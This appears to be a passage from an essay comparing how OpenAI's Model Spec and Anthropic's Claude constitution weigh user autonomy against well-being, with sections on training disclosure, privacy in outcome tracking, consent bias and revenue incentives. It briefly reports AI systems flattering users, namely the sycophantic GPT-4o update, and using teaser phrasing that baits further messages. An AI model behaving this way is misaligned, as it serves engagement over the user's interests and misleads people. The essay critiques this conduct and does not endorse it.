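OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority. If two instructions from the same user conflict, the model normally follows the later one. It may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. Under these rules, Alice would probably get a reminder and then the fast food she had asked the assistant to keep her from getting.

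To avoid paternalism, OpenAI lets users override as many of the instructions in its Model Spec as possible. OpenAI still wants the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. It revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to these rules.

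*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for takes a similar position on personal problems, where the assistant should be "guiding—not deciding". But in the same post, OpenAI's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That test relies on the staff's judgment, and the person using ChatGPT might disagree with it.

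Anthropic gives the assistant more room to interpret what a user needs. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their right to make decisions about their own lives. They want it to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude should draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, in which flattery is usually considered corrosive and moralising disrespectful. That wisdom offers less guidance on subjects such as divorce, where traditions differ widely.

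Claude could therefore take Alice's original request more seriously, though it might well help her order the food too. OpenAI's rule makes the result easier to predict. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgment makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate, but they think strict rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated.

### What they disclose about training

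Both companies describe only in outline how these documents contribute to training. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of replies, which it then uses to update the model. When OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), it planned to give the document to researchers and data labellers as guidelines for creating RLHF data.

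OpenAI has disclosed some training signals, including the thumbs-based reward in the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the sycophancy score it used for GPT-5. But the Model Spec deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe. Readers of the Model Spec and the constitution can't learn how much a thumbs-up, a return visit or a user's later satisfaction counts in training, so they can't tell which signal takes priority when immediate approval conflicts with the company's stated aims.

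Publishing an aim also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI now publishes a set of tests based on the Model Spec and reports that its models' compliance has improved over time. These tests measure whether a model behaves as OpenAI intended, and a model could pass them all without its users being any better off.

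The documents can also be hard for users to understand. Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to users and the public. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the Model Spec primarily for people.

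Anderson and colleagues propose that companies state whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and publish after each update how often that mode agrees or disagrees with users. Someone choosing between modes would probably find these specifics more useful than a long statement of values.

### Following people outside the chat

To train for later outcomes, a company has to find out what happened to people after they closed the chat. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls for plausible ways to collect well-being data "from and about users". This data can also involve other people. To learn whether advice about a quarrel with a sister worked, a developer might want to read the messages that followed, but the sister never agreed to that. BITE likewise had to process emails from people who had no say in it.

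Anderson and colleagues also want a well-being mode to watch for worrying patterns within conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, disrupted sleep or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. This could help someone in trouble, but it requires the company to keep assessing the user's state of mind.

Their answer to the privacy objection is to collect as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. One question after a month is much less intrusive than access to someone's inbox. But it can't detect harm the user hasn't noticed, and looking for that harm means collecting more data.

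Asking for consent is necessary, but it can make the results less representative. Someone planning to leave a controlling partner, for instance, has a strong reason to refuse any follow-up. Suppose 20% of users agree to take part in a trial of a more candid assistant. It raises the share of good outcomes by 10 percentage points among people like them, but lowers it by 5 points among everyone else. The overall effect is:

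0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 points

The trial would show a gain of 10 points, and the company would release an assistant that made its users worse off on average. Random assignment wouldn't reveal the problem, because both groups would include only people who had agreed to take part. Offering more money might persuade some of the others to join, but those with the most to hide would probably still refuse.

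### Revenue and trust

Good advice sometimes leads people to use an assistant less. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. This is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT at work every week, but less so for someone who subscribes to get through a divorce and cancels once they feel better.

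OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this conflict by forbidding the assistant to pursue revenue as a goal. In one example, a free user is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for user benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though this leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial.

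In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which encourages people to send another message. This shows that an assistant can behave as though it was trained for engagement, despite a published rule against pursuing revenue. OpenAI didn't explain how the model came to use such phrases, so they aren't evidence that the company did train for engagement.

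Anthropic has commercial pressures too. Askell and colleagues describe Claude as central to the company's commercial success, which pays for its research, but they also tell Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance.

Companies also have a financial reason to avoid harming people, because users who feel misled may leave. The GPT-4o update drew public criticism, and OpenAI hurriedly withdrew it. But this pressure works only if users notice the harm and blame the assistant for it. It does little to prevent dependence that users don't mind, since those users are likely to keep paying.
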